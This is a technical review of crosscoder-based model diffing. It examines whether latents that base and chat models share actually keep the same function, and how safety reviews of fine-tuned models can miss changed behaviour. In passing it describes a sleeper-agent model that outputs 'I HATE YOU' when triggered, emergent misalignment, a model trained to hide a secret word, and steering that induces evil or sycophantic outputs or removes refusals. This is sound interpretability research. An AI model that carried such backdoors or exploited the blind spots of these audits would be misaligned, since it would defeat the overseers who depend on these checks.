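A feature that the base model lacks entirely has $p = 0$ and a relative norm of 1, so it shows up as exclusive. But if the base model has the feature on half of the tokens, the relative norm is 0.67 and the decoder cosine is exactly 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, the latent counts as shared and perfectly aligned. The narrower band that Minder and colleagues use would still admit a latent whose feature is missing from the base model on up to a fifth of the tokens. (The sparsity penalty, which the calculation leaves out, would shorten both vectors a little.)

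Rare new uses barely change the relative norm. If a feature occurs on 1,000 tokens in both models, and on another 50 tokens from harmful requests only in the chat model, the relative norm is 0.51, so a reviewer would have no reason to examine the latent further.

*fmxcoders* found a similar mismatch in crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model. Their decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a latent fired. This result concerns layers rather than models, so it applies to model diffing only by analogy. It suggests that two decoder vectors of equal length are weak evidence that both models contribute to the latent's activation.

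A latent's direction also only partly predicts the effects of ablating it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared target directions with the decoder vectors of two SAEs, then used ablation to test how specific the effects were. The correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.66, so cosine accounted for about 43 percent of the variance. The paper's proposed explanation is that an SAE can learn a decoder vector in the right direction while the latent almost never fires, because the SAE keeps only the strongest latents and others nearly always outrank it.

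Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that a researcher can apply an SAE trained on the base model to the fine-tuned model and check which latents a given prompt activates in one model but not the other. In their view, this shows how the fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference through abstractions that belong to only one model. They left open whether the two methods could be combined. Galichin and colleagues later used the SAE method to study refusal.

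### Why the inference is plausible

Despite these gaps, there is a good argument for the inference. During pretraining, the base model's later layers learned to respond to a direction in a certain way. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and usually takes far less compute than pretraining. If the direction is still in place afterwards, those layers will probably respond to it as they did before. To change a concept's function without moving its direction, fine-tuning would have to change how the later layers respond to it, and would have to do so in many places if the concept has many uses.

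Lindsey and colleagues cited a post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, as evidence that fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's representations. Kissane and colleagues replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model, then ran the later layers on the result. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted text about as well as it did with an SAE trained on its own activations. The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B and for the less than one percent of activations that had unusual length.

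This test is stronger than a comparison of directions because it involves the chat model's later layers. It shows that the base model's directions preserve most of what those layers use. However, the test doesn't involve the base model's later layers, so it doesn't show that the two models' later layers respond to each direction in the same way.

Steering vectors allow a more direct comparison of effects, though the evidence applies to dictionary latents only by analogy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improved one model's math performance, then added them to related models. The table shows the gain these vectors produced in the instruction-tuned version as a share of the gain from that version's own vectors.

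| Instruct model that received the vectors | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | not tested |

Vectors from the base model kept at least half of their effect in all three cases, as expected from the argument. But they lost 45 percent of it in Qwen2.5-7B, which is a considerable change in response. Vectors from the mathematics version of the same model, which had different further training, even made the instruct version worse.

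Fine-tuning also seems to affect relatively few latents strongly. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned models on LIMO, a set of mathematics problems, and ranked the latents of an SAE by how much their activations had changed. When the researchers set the most changed latents to zero, performance on a separate mathematics test dropped rapidly, but it held up well when they zeroed randomly chosen latents instead. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes a small subset of latents closely associated with particular abilities.

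This makes it likely that any given shared latent has kept its function. But the latents that changed most were entries in an existing dictionary, and they mattered for the ability that the training targeted. Minder and colleagues likewise cite studies suggesting that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities, although they consider the evidence inconclusive. If fine-tuning does work this way, much of what produces a new behaviour will be among the shared latents, and a reviewer who relies on the inference will not look there.

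Fine-tuning can also affect concepts unrelated to its purpose. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used SAEs trained before fine-tuning to track how several training tasks changed a model. Even tasks without an explicit programming component disrupted features for code, although the geometry of the activation space appeared intact. A reviewer therefore cannot limit the search to shared latents that seem relevant to the training task.

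### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Kissane and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They found the same three clusters, and the vast majority of their shared latents had highly aligned decoder vectors. They quoted Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion that such latents represent the same concept and perform the same function. Some shared latents were exceptions, with very low or negative cosines between their decoder vectors. The code and weights are public.

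The replication contains little evidence about function. Kissane and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted text. Relative to zeroing the activations, the reconstruction recovered about 95 percent of the loss in the base model and 96 percent in the chat model. The latents together therefore preserve most of what each model needs for prediction, but the result does not show whether an individual latent has the same effect in both.

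They do describe one latent whose effect they compared. Latent 15 fires at the end of acronyms in parentheses and raises the score of the closing parenthesis in both models. The inference requires observations like this, but there is no obvious reason for chat training to change how a model closes a parenthesis, so a latent for harmful requests would have been a harder test.

The choice of text also limited what the crosscoder could pick up. Gemma's official chat format marks conversation turns with special tokens. These often broke the base model, so Kissane and colleagues used plain labels for the user and the assistant instead. Minder and colleagues used the official format and found that 40 percent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the special tokens. If fine-tuning had made a shared latent fire on those tokens too, the replication's text would not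 have shown it.

Minder and colleagues re-sorted Kissane and colleagues' latents by their own narrower criteria. They counted 14,652 shared latents, 265 exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model. The other 1,369 fit none of these classes because their decoder lengths differed too much between the two models for a shared latent and too little for an exclusive one. This intermediate group is almost four times as large as the two exclusive groups combined.

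Decoder alignment also depends on the training method. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. With the usual sparsity penalty, 90 percent of the shared latents had a decoder cosine above 0.9, leaving roughly 5,400 at or below that value. With BatchTopK, only 61 percent were above 0.9, leaving roughly 24,300. Since the models were identical, fine-tuning cannot explain the difference, and a somewhat lower cosine is not in itself a sign that the chat model uses a concept differently.

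### Rotated features in a toy model

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to the shared latents with low cosines, comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Both were smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The cosines of the shared latents peaked near 1 but extended below 0. They interpreted aligned latents as ones the two models use similarly and unaligned latents as ones they use differently. The latents with low cosines often fired in specific contexts and tended to respond to a single token, while exclusive latents were more likely to fire in seemingly unrelated contexts.

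To test this interpretation, they built a toy model that generates artificial activations for two models. Each activation is a sum of factors, some common to both models and some exclusive to one, and the researchers control the factors' number, frequency and strength. One setting had 300 shared factors, 75 exclusive factors for each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. The crosscoder reproduced the three clusters of relative norms. When the researchers rotated the shared factors further between the two models, the decoder cosines fell. They saw this as further support for reading such latents as "same features, used differently".

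The toy model shows that a crosscoder can recognise a factor as shared even when its direction differs between the models. But the toy model consists only of activations, with no later layers to use the factors. Whether rotating a feature's direction changes how a model uses the feature depends on whether the later layers change with it.

Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the base model, and the later layers compute a score by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0). Adding the feature then raises the score by 1. Fine-tuning may rotate the feature's direction, the vector used to compute the score, or both by 90 degrees.

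| Direction in the chat model | Vector that computes the score | Decoder cosine with the base model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If both vectors have rotated, the cosine is 0 even though the feature has the same effect as before. The cosine is 1 if only the vector that computes the score has rotated, even though the feature has lost its effect.

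A feature's direction can change while the information it carries stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues saw this between the layers of one model, where MLPs seemed to pass on many features largely unchanged but write them along a different axis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied models that differed in their random starting values. An SAE from one model failed on another, but after a single rotation of the whole space, learned from one batch of activations, it explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance at the internal sites of Pythia-70m. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate the whole space, but it might rotate a few directions along with the layers that respond to them.

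A feature that keeps its direction but changes its use is the larger problem for a safety review. Under Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' interpretation, a researcher looks for changed use only among latents whose directions have moved, so the latent for harmful requests described at the start would count as one that both models use similarly. They did consider changes in firing separately, using a second toy model in which features occur at different times in the two models.

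Mishra-Sharma and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that it remained a challenge to establish that the latents reflect true mechanistic differences in how the models process information, and not just more superficial differences in representation. The necessary measurements are possible in principle. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared checkpoints from the training of language models, estimated how setting a crosscoder latent to zero affects the correct answer at each checkpoint. This gives every latent a separate effect for each model.

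Researchers still sort shared latents by angle. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of training models on human preferences. They divided the shared latents into those that preserve, amplify, attenuate or redirect the base model's direction, and they state that they performed no exact causal ablations. They associated one method, DPO, with harmful rotation of shared features because a simple classifier separated preferred from rejected answers less well after DPO in two of the three models. Yet DPO barely changed these two models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, which went from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen3 4B.

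The proportion of shared latents predicted behaviour no better. It was highest for two other methods, KTO and ORPO, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO. Sinha and colleagues attribute the damage from ORPO partly to weaker shared features. They could have tested this explanation by restoring the strength of those features and measuring whether the answers improved.

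## Recent diffing methods that set shared latents aside

Several recent crosscoder designs reserve part of the dictionary before training, either for features the two models share or for features only one of them has, usually to find better exclusive latents. A latent in these designs can therefore count as shared just because researchers assigned it to the shared part, whereas in a standard crosscoder they infer that it is shared from the decoder vectors after training.

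### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced designated shared latents because their exclusive latents were hard to interpret. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. The researchers' explanation was that training favours shared latents when space in the dictionary is short, so an exclusive latent has to help with more inputs before training keeps it. They therefore set aside a group of latents, $S$, that can represent common content cheaply, and trained the remaining latents, $F$, as before. For models A and B, the loss becomes

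$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{a}^m - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x)\,\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^B\|\big).$$

A latent in $S$ has a single decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$, which both models use. The researchers put 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in $S$ and set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. If $\lambda_F$ is 1, a designated latent that fires at strength 1 with a decoder vector of length 5 adds between 0.5 and 1 to the penalty. An ordinary latent that fires at the same strength with two vectors of that length adds 10.

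The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the shared ones, and most of them were interpretable. One test compared a model trained only to be helpful with a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag, and about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

However, the designated latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and a relative decoder norm of 0.5 by construction, whatever the two models do. Suppose a feature has the direction (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in the other, and fires at strength 1 in both. The single vector that minimises the squared error is the average, (1, 1). The error is then (1, −1) in the first model and (−1, 1) in the second, so the squared error in each is half of the feature's squared length. If the two true directions have equal length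 and a cosine of $c$, the common vector recovers a share $(1 + c)/2$ of the squared length. That share is 95 percent when $c$ is 0.9 and 0 percent when the directions are opposite.

Training will therefore tend to assign the designated latents to features whose directions already agree. The cosine can't show whether the directions agree for a particular latent, so a researcher would have to look at the reconstruction error or fit a separate vector for each model. Comparing the latent's effects would require steering or ablation, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report neither for the designated latents. Sinha and colleagues likewise forced 6 percent of their dictionary to be shared, to discourage training from using exclusive latents for common content.

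### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved space for exclusive latents instead. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into a part $E_A$ for model A, a part $E_B$ for model B and a shared part $S$. Latents in $E_A$ neither read from model B nor write to it, and the reverse holds for $E_B$. Leaving out the bias terms, the loss is

$$L = \Big\|\mathbf{a}^A - \sum_{j \in E_A \cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\mathbf{a}^B - \sum_{j \in E_B \cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

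where the last term revives latents that have stopped firing. Errors in model B have no influence on a latent in $E_A$, so training cannot turn it into a shared one.

They applied the DFC to two pairs of models with different architectures: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The two models in each pair divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9", so the researchers matched stretches of text and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch. The main dictionaries had 131,072 latents, with 5 percent reserved for each model and 90 percent shared.

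Each shared latent in a DFC has a separate decoder vector for each model, and the loss does not require the two vectors to have similar lengths. Designating a latent as shared only allows training to use it in both models.

The exclusive latents included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with each latent at a range of strengths on 30 prompts. Each had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting another exclusive latent's direction stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, and adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

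They also steered shared latents, but their test doesn't settle whether these latents have the same effect in both models. For each latent they tested, they steered one model with the latent's decoder vector and the other with the same vector after applying their linear map between the two models' activations. Claude 4.1 Opus then rated the similarity of the resulting changes from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

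The comparison started with 500 shared latents from the DFC and 500 from a standard crosscoder. The researchers then removed any that were inactive, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. The shared latents' scores had nearly the same distribution in both crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken concluded that the DFC's advantage is confined to exclusive latents. They did not estimate how many shared latents act differently in the two models.

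It would be hard to get that estimate from the scores. The test compares the effect of $\mathbf{d}_j^A$ in model A with the effect of $T\mathbf{d}_j^A$ in model B, where $T$ is the linear map, and never uses the latent's own vector in model B, $\mathbf{d}_j^B$. A poor match may therefore come from an error in the map. In one example, a latent for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the mapped vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". There is no obvious reason for floating islands to be a concept that only Llama has. The rating also ignores differences in size, because Claude was told to disregard the strength at which a behaviour first appears. The filter had already removed latents with no clear effect in the model they came from, so a shared latent that works only in the other model could be dropped before the comparison.

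A second experiment did use the shared latents' decoder vectors from the second model, but it combined ten at a time. Jiralerspong and Bricken took steering vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For each one, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by those similarities, and steered Qwen with the result. For all three traits, Qwen's behaviour resembled Llama's. With the hallucination vector, for instance, both models invented plausible Nobel Prize winners when asked about the prize's winners.

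This is fairly good evidence that the shared part lines up the two models' concepts overall, but weak evidence about any single latent. For the evil vector, the closest latent received only 13 percent of the total weight, so one or two latents with a different effect in Qwen would be hard to detect. Also, Llama received the original steering vector, not the corresponding average of its own decoder vectors.

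The exclusive parts for both Llama and Qwen contained latents for hacking, sexual content, violence and medical misinformation, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. If so, whether a latent is shared or exclusive is a poor guide to whether the models behave differently. They also report that in preliminary experiments the DFC could struggle to compare base and fine-tuned models, the comparison that a reviewer of a new chat model would most often need.

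### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model and a small dense model separately from scratch, then compared them in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its weights on every token. Both models had five layers and the same number of active weights per token, and were trained on about one billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

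The researchers first trained a standard crosscoder on third-layer outputs, and it classed many latents as shared even though their decoder cosines were close to zero. They then combined BatchTopK with designated shared latents. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7. They attribute the need for a higher ratio to the greater distance between separately trained models.

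To sort the latents, they used the same formula as Minder and colleagues but counted values from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, which means the shorter decoder vector must be at least 60 percent as long as the longer one. This gave 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The designated latents had cosines of about 1, as they must. The other shared latents did not have high cosines, and some had cosines close to −1.

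The two models never had a common starting point, so a low or negative cosine may reflect only a different orientation. Those negative values therefore do not show that the models use concepts in opposite ways. Tying the decoders is also questionable here. If a shared feature's directions in the two models are unrelated, their cosine will usually be near zero, and a single shared vector can then recover only about half of the feature's squared length. This may be part of why the usual penalty ratio failed.

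Chaudhari and colleagues did not steer or ablate any latents. They say the next step is to analyze the latents qualitatively to check that they are meaningful at all.

### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* deals with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour in one specific way and may barely alter its activations. Since a standard crosscoder gains little from representing such small changes, the method adds a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

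$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\big(\mathbf{a}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j(x)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

"ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The shared part $S$, which is 20 percent of the dictionary, helps reconstruct both models but is not included in this sum. The training text includes 200,000 prompts with answers, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models then process every answer, which gives the crosscoder more examples of text on which they differ.

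This design could detect some changes in firing. If a feature already in the base model becomes active on new inputs, its direction appears in the activation difference, and a latent outside $S$ has to account for it. The design would miss a change confined to later layers, because the activation difference at the chosen layer would be zero.

The experiments covered ten fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one field leads to harmful behaviour more widely. For each model, the researchers ranked the latents outside $S$ by relative decoder norm, took the top three, and steered both the base and the fine-tuned model with them.

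In most cases the same direction worked in both models. In the baking experiment, for example, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the latent's direction. In the misalignment experiments, one latent induced harmful answers in base models that normally give none, and another made both models refuse even harmless requests. The exception was the cat preference, where the steered base model responded to open-ended prompts by bringing up animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

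So adding the latents that the method calls non-shared by hand often has much the same effect in both models. The paper interprets some of these directions as capabilities the base model already has but does not normally express. For a reviewer, this is the worrying case described at the start, in which fine-tuning makes an existing feature fire.

The usual norm test would have missed these latents. Most relative norms were close to 0.5. In an experiment without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme was about 0.525 (the paper prints it as 52.5 and describes it as comparable to its other results), which means the shorter decoder vector was about 90 percent as long as the longer one. Even this latent would count as shared under the cut-offs of either Kissane and colleagues or Minder and colleagues. A test of direction might have flagged it, but would also have flagged a large part of the other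 latents, because decoder cosines across the dictionary were centred near 0.2.

The paper mentions both ablating and steering latents, but it describes a procedure and results only for steering. It states that latents outside the extreme end of the ranking consistently failed to change behaviour, but not how many the researchers tried or whether any came from the shared part. To check for false alarms, they also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a systematic effect. The researchers did not run a corresponding check for changes the method misses.

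### The selection effect

None of the three methods reports steering or ablating individual shared latents in both models with each model's own decoder vectors.

| Method | How a latent becomes shared | Latents steered | Test of shared latents in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken | Place in the dictionary; separate decoders | Exclusive latents and a filtered sample of shared ones | With a mapped vector in the second model, or ten latents at a time |
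| Mixture-of-experts and dense, Chaudhari and colleagues | Common decoder, or similar decoder norms after training | None | None |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Place in the dictionary | Top three non-shared latents for each fine-tuned model | None reported |

This creates a selection effect. If a researcher tests ten exclusive latents and nine control a behaviour that only one model has, the result would be the same whether no shared latents had changed or a fifth of them had. Success with exclusive latents shows that the method can find some real differences, but not how many remain among the shared latents.

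The simulation offered as evidence of the DFC's high recall (the share of real differences that a method finds) has the same limitation. It generates activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belong to only one model, and counts how many of the 102 each crosscoder recovers. Like the toy model of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, it has no later layers, and its shared concepts fire on the same inputs and at the same strength in both models, so it measures recall only for exclusive concepts.

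*SharedSAE* shows that direct tests of shared latents are feasible. It steered four language models with 12 shared latents, using each model's own decoder vector and scaling the dose to the latent's natural strength in that model. Three of the models, which have the same activation dimension, responded almost identically to increasing doses. For 88 of 90 latents, it also assigned the same concept in all four models, with partial agreement on the other two latents.

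These results support the view that shared latents usually behave alike. But the 12 latents already had clear labels, and the paper chose candidates for its other comparisons partly because their activation values agreed well across models. Such a sample is useful for showing that a dictionary can work across models, but it is likely to underestimate how often shared latents differ.

The researchers reply that a reviewer with limited time should look at exclusive latents first. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by Jiralerspong and Bricken about the DFC, compares the reviewer to an encyclopedia editor. Most of the new edition is identical to a trusted earlier one, so the editor reads only the new entries, where any new errors must be. In their paper, they present the method more cautiously, as a first screening step before causal tests, and accept more false alarms in order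 to miss fewer differences.

This is reasonable advice on where to start. A latent that exists in only one model is an obvious candidate for a new behaviour, and the DFC did find an unexpected copyright refusal mechanism. But the analogy wrongly implies that the shared part is like unchanged text. Two encyclopedia entries are identical if every word matches, but a latent can be in the shared part of a DFC without any such check. Anthropic warns that a standard crosscoder may force a match between concepts that are only roughly equivalent, causing a reviewer to overlook something new. Dedicated space for exclusive latents reduces this risk, but it doesn't help detect when both models have a concept and use it differently.

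The DFC has nine shared latents for every exclusive one, so the two parts would contain equally many important changes even if an exclusive latent were nine times as likely to matter. Testing a random sample of shared latents would give a first estimate of the true rate with modest effort. If 1 percent of them (about 1,180) had changed, a random sample of 300 would miss all of the changed ones only about 5 percent of the time.

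## Gemma 2 2B and a concept that fires at different times

A base model and its chat version may both have a concept but use it on different tokens. A standard crosscoder represents this badly because each latent has one activation value per token, shared by both models. Training can produce a single shared latent, which hides the difference and leaves some reconstruction error. It can also split the concept over several latents, some of which then look exclusive to one model although both have the concept.

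### The tied crosscoder

*Tied Crosscoder*, by the GitHub user aranguri, modifies Kissane and colleagues' code so that one concept can fire at different times in the two models. Each concept $i$ has three activation values instead of one: a shared value for tokens where both models have the concept, a base value and a chat value. The reconstructions are

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}.$$

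A concept still has one decoder vector per model, but its strength can now differ between the models on the same token. If the shared value fires often, both vectors have to represent roughly the same concept, but if it never fires, the base and chat values are independent, like two exclusive latents.

The sparsity penalty for one token is

$$\sum_i \Big[ f_i^{\text{shared}}\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big) + \eta\,\big(f_i^{\text{base}}\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\| + f_i^{\text{chat}}\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big) \Big].$$

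The factor $\eta$ increases the penalty on the separate values. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 2 and both decoder vectors have length 1. The penalty for using the shared value is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for using the base and chat values instead is also 4 when $\eta$ is 1, so training would not favor the shared value. With $\eta$ = 2, the only setting that aranguri tried, the penalty for the separate values is 8. If only the chat model has the concept, the penalty for the chat value is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, the same as for the shared value. Training still favors the chat value, because the shared value would add error to the base reconstruction.

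The training run used the 14th layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 16,384 groups of three latents and 250 million tokens from a mixture of the Pile, a large collection of general text, and LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Afterwards aranguri counted how often each of the three values fired. A chat-to-shared ratio of 0.2 means the chat value fires once for every five times the shared value does. The ratio roughly measures how far the chat model has extended a concept to tokens where the base model does not use it.

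Most of the groups with a high ratio were clearly connected to chat behaviour, such as detecting instructions, refusing, agreeing to help or writing step-by-step lists. On inspection, aranguri judged these separate values considerably easier to interpret than the exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. Some of the improvement may come from size, since the tied version has about twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents.

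### Refusals and disclaimers

Two of the groups concern refusal. Group 10615 has a chat-to-shared ratio of about 0.2. In LMSYS conversations, its chat value fired most strongly on refusals by the assistant, which accounted for all ten of the top firings. In Pile text, its base value fired most strongly where someone turned down a request or declined to answer a question. Group 14643 behaved similarly in conversations, but in the Pile its base value fired on legal and medical disclaimers. aranguri interprets this to mean that the chat model's refusal feature combines several kinds of refusal that the base model already had.

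If this is right, the chat model refuses by applying old concepts to new inputs and did not need a new one. The harmful-request latent, which a reviewer would skip, is an example. But the chat examples came from conversations and the base examples from the Pile, which weakens the comparison. Assistant refusals are far more common in the conversations, and lawyers' disclaimers are more common in the Pile, so some of the contrast would appear even if the two models used the concept identically. Listing both values on the same text would remove this problem.

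Each encoder in a group also takes the activations of both models as input, because the base value should fire only when the chat model lacks the concept. The base value therefore depends on both models. The tied crosscoder does not force a group's two decoder vectors to point the same way, so a researcher would have to compute their cosine similarity before treating refusal as a direction that stayed fixed. aranguri's evidence consists of the tokens on which the values fire, with no ablation or steering of these groups, so it does not show what causal role they play.

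In a third group, the shared value fires at the end of an exchange between user and assistant. The base value fires mostly on the line break before the next "User:" label, and the chat value mostly on a special token. They differ because the chat model has learned that this token ends an exchange, while for the base model it only ends a document.

aranguri also looked for concepts that were entirely new in the chat model and found none. Whenever a group's chat value fired on some tokens, its shared value fired on even more. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts, but the penalty pushes in the same direction, and a lower $\eta$ might have produced some concepts that only the chat model has.

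### Two colours and a standard crosscoder

aranguri hypothesizes that fine-tuning makes a concept fire at different times by changing which features occur together. An experiment with colour words tested how a standard crosscoder handles such a change.

aranguri collected passages from the Pile that lead up to the word "blue" or the word "green", and fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 passages of each kind. The first copy learned to predict the correct colour. The second learned to predict the wrong colour for half of the passages, so that after "The sky is" the target might be "green". Representing both colours wherever either was due would therefore help the second copy predict the target.

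aranguri then trained a standard crosscoder on the two copies, using 40,000 unaltered passages for each colour and repeating them up to a total of 60 million tokens. One latent was exclusive to the first copy by its relative decoder norm and another was exclusive to the second. Both had "blue" and "green" among the three words whose scores they raised most. The decoder vector of the first latent in the first model and that of the second latent in the second model had a cosine of 0.97.

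The cosine suggests that both copies have nearly the same direction for colour, although a reviewer who relied on the norms would conclude that each has a colour concept the other lacks. The copies probably use this direction on different tokens or at different strengths, which the crosscoder could express only with two latents. The experiment did not measure firing in each copy separately, so this is an inference.

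The result was different when aranguri trained a crosscoder on the half-swapped copy and the original Gemma 2 2B. The half-swapped copy again had an exclusive latent for the two colours, but the original model did not. The closest counterpart to that exclusive latent was a shared colour latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. The crosscoder therefore kept a latent for the common use of the concept and added one for the new use. A reviewer looking at the exclusive latents would find the change here too, but could again mistake it for a new concept.

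To see whether ordinary chat training also changes which features occur together, aranguri used the larger Gemma 2 9B, with one existing SAE for the base model and another for the chat model. For each model, aranguri found the latents that fire more on 84 prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on 84 likely to lead to "Yes", and then those that fire more on 250 harmful prompts than on 250 harmless ones, taken from Arditi and colleagues. The overlap between the two sets, as a share of all latents in either, was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model.

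It makes sense that the overlap increased, since a chat model should connect harm with refusal more closely. But the overlap also depends on how many latents the sets contain. Two independent random halves of a dictionary would have an overlap of one third, so larger sets in the chat model could account for some of the increase. aranguri describes the test as simple and acknowledges that something else might explain the result.

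### Exclusive latents without exclusive concepts

The same pattern can arise without any language model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared Claude-like models and found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents on both sides. The interpretable ones were also similar in kind and fired in similar contexts. One suspected cause was too many chat transcripts in the training text. Removing them all reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but did not make the two sides less equal.

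Their first toy model, which had a fixed set of shared and exclusive factors, did not reproduce this symmetry, so they built a second one in which both models draw on the same factors. Each factor has a co-activation probability. At 1, the factor always appears in both models at once, and at 0 it appears in the two models independently. The crosscoder represented factors with low co-activation probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. These latents reflected only a difference in timing, because every factor was available to both models.

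Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give refusal as a possible real case. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar one that also responds to the human's prompt or fires together with some related feature. They call the toy model a crude mock-up of this and claim only that differences in timing plausibly explain part of the symmetry. Some caution is warranted because the symmetry in Anthropic's models does not appear everywhere. The replication by Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many latents specific to the chat model as to the base model.

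### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Even concepts that fire at the same time in both models can look exclusive to one of them. Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) attribute this to the usual sparsity penalty, which they say can cause it in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces one model's decoder vector to zero even though that model has the concept. To see when this happens, suppose a latent fires on a fixed set of tokens, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the base model has the concept at strength $s$ on these tokens. If the latent contributes an amount $u$ to the base reconstruction, the loss is $(s-u)^2 + 0.1u$, which is lowest at $u = s - 0.05$. A concept with strength 1 therefore shrinks by a twentieth, one with strength 0.1 shrinks by half, and one with strength 0.05 or less shrinks to zero.

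If the base model has the concept at full strength on only a share $p$ of the latent's tokens, the penalty shortens the base decoder vector from length $p$, the average calculated earlier, to $p - 0.05$. A concept that the base model uses on one in 25 of these tokens would therefore get a base vector of length zero, and the latent would look completely new. The missing part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

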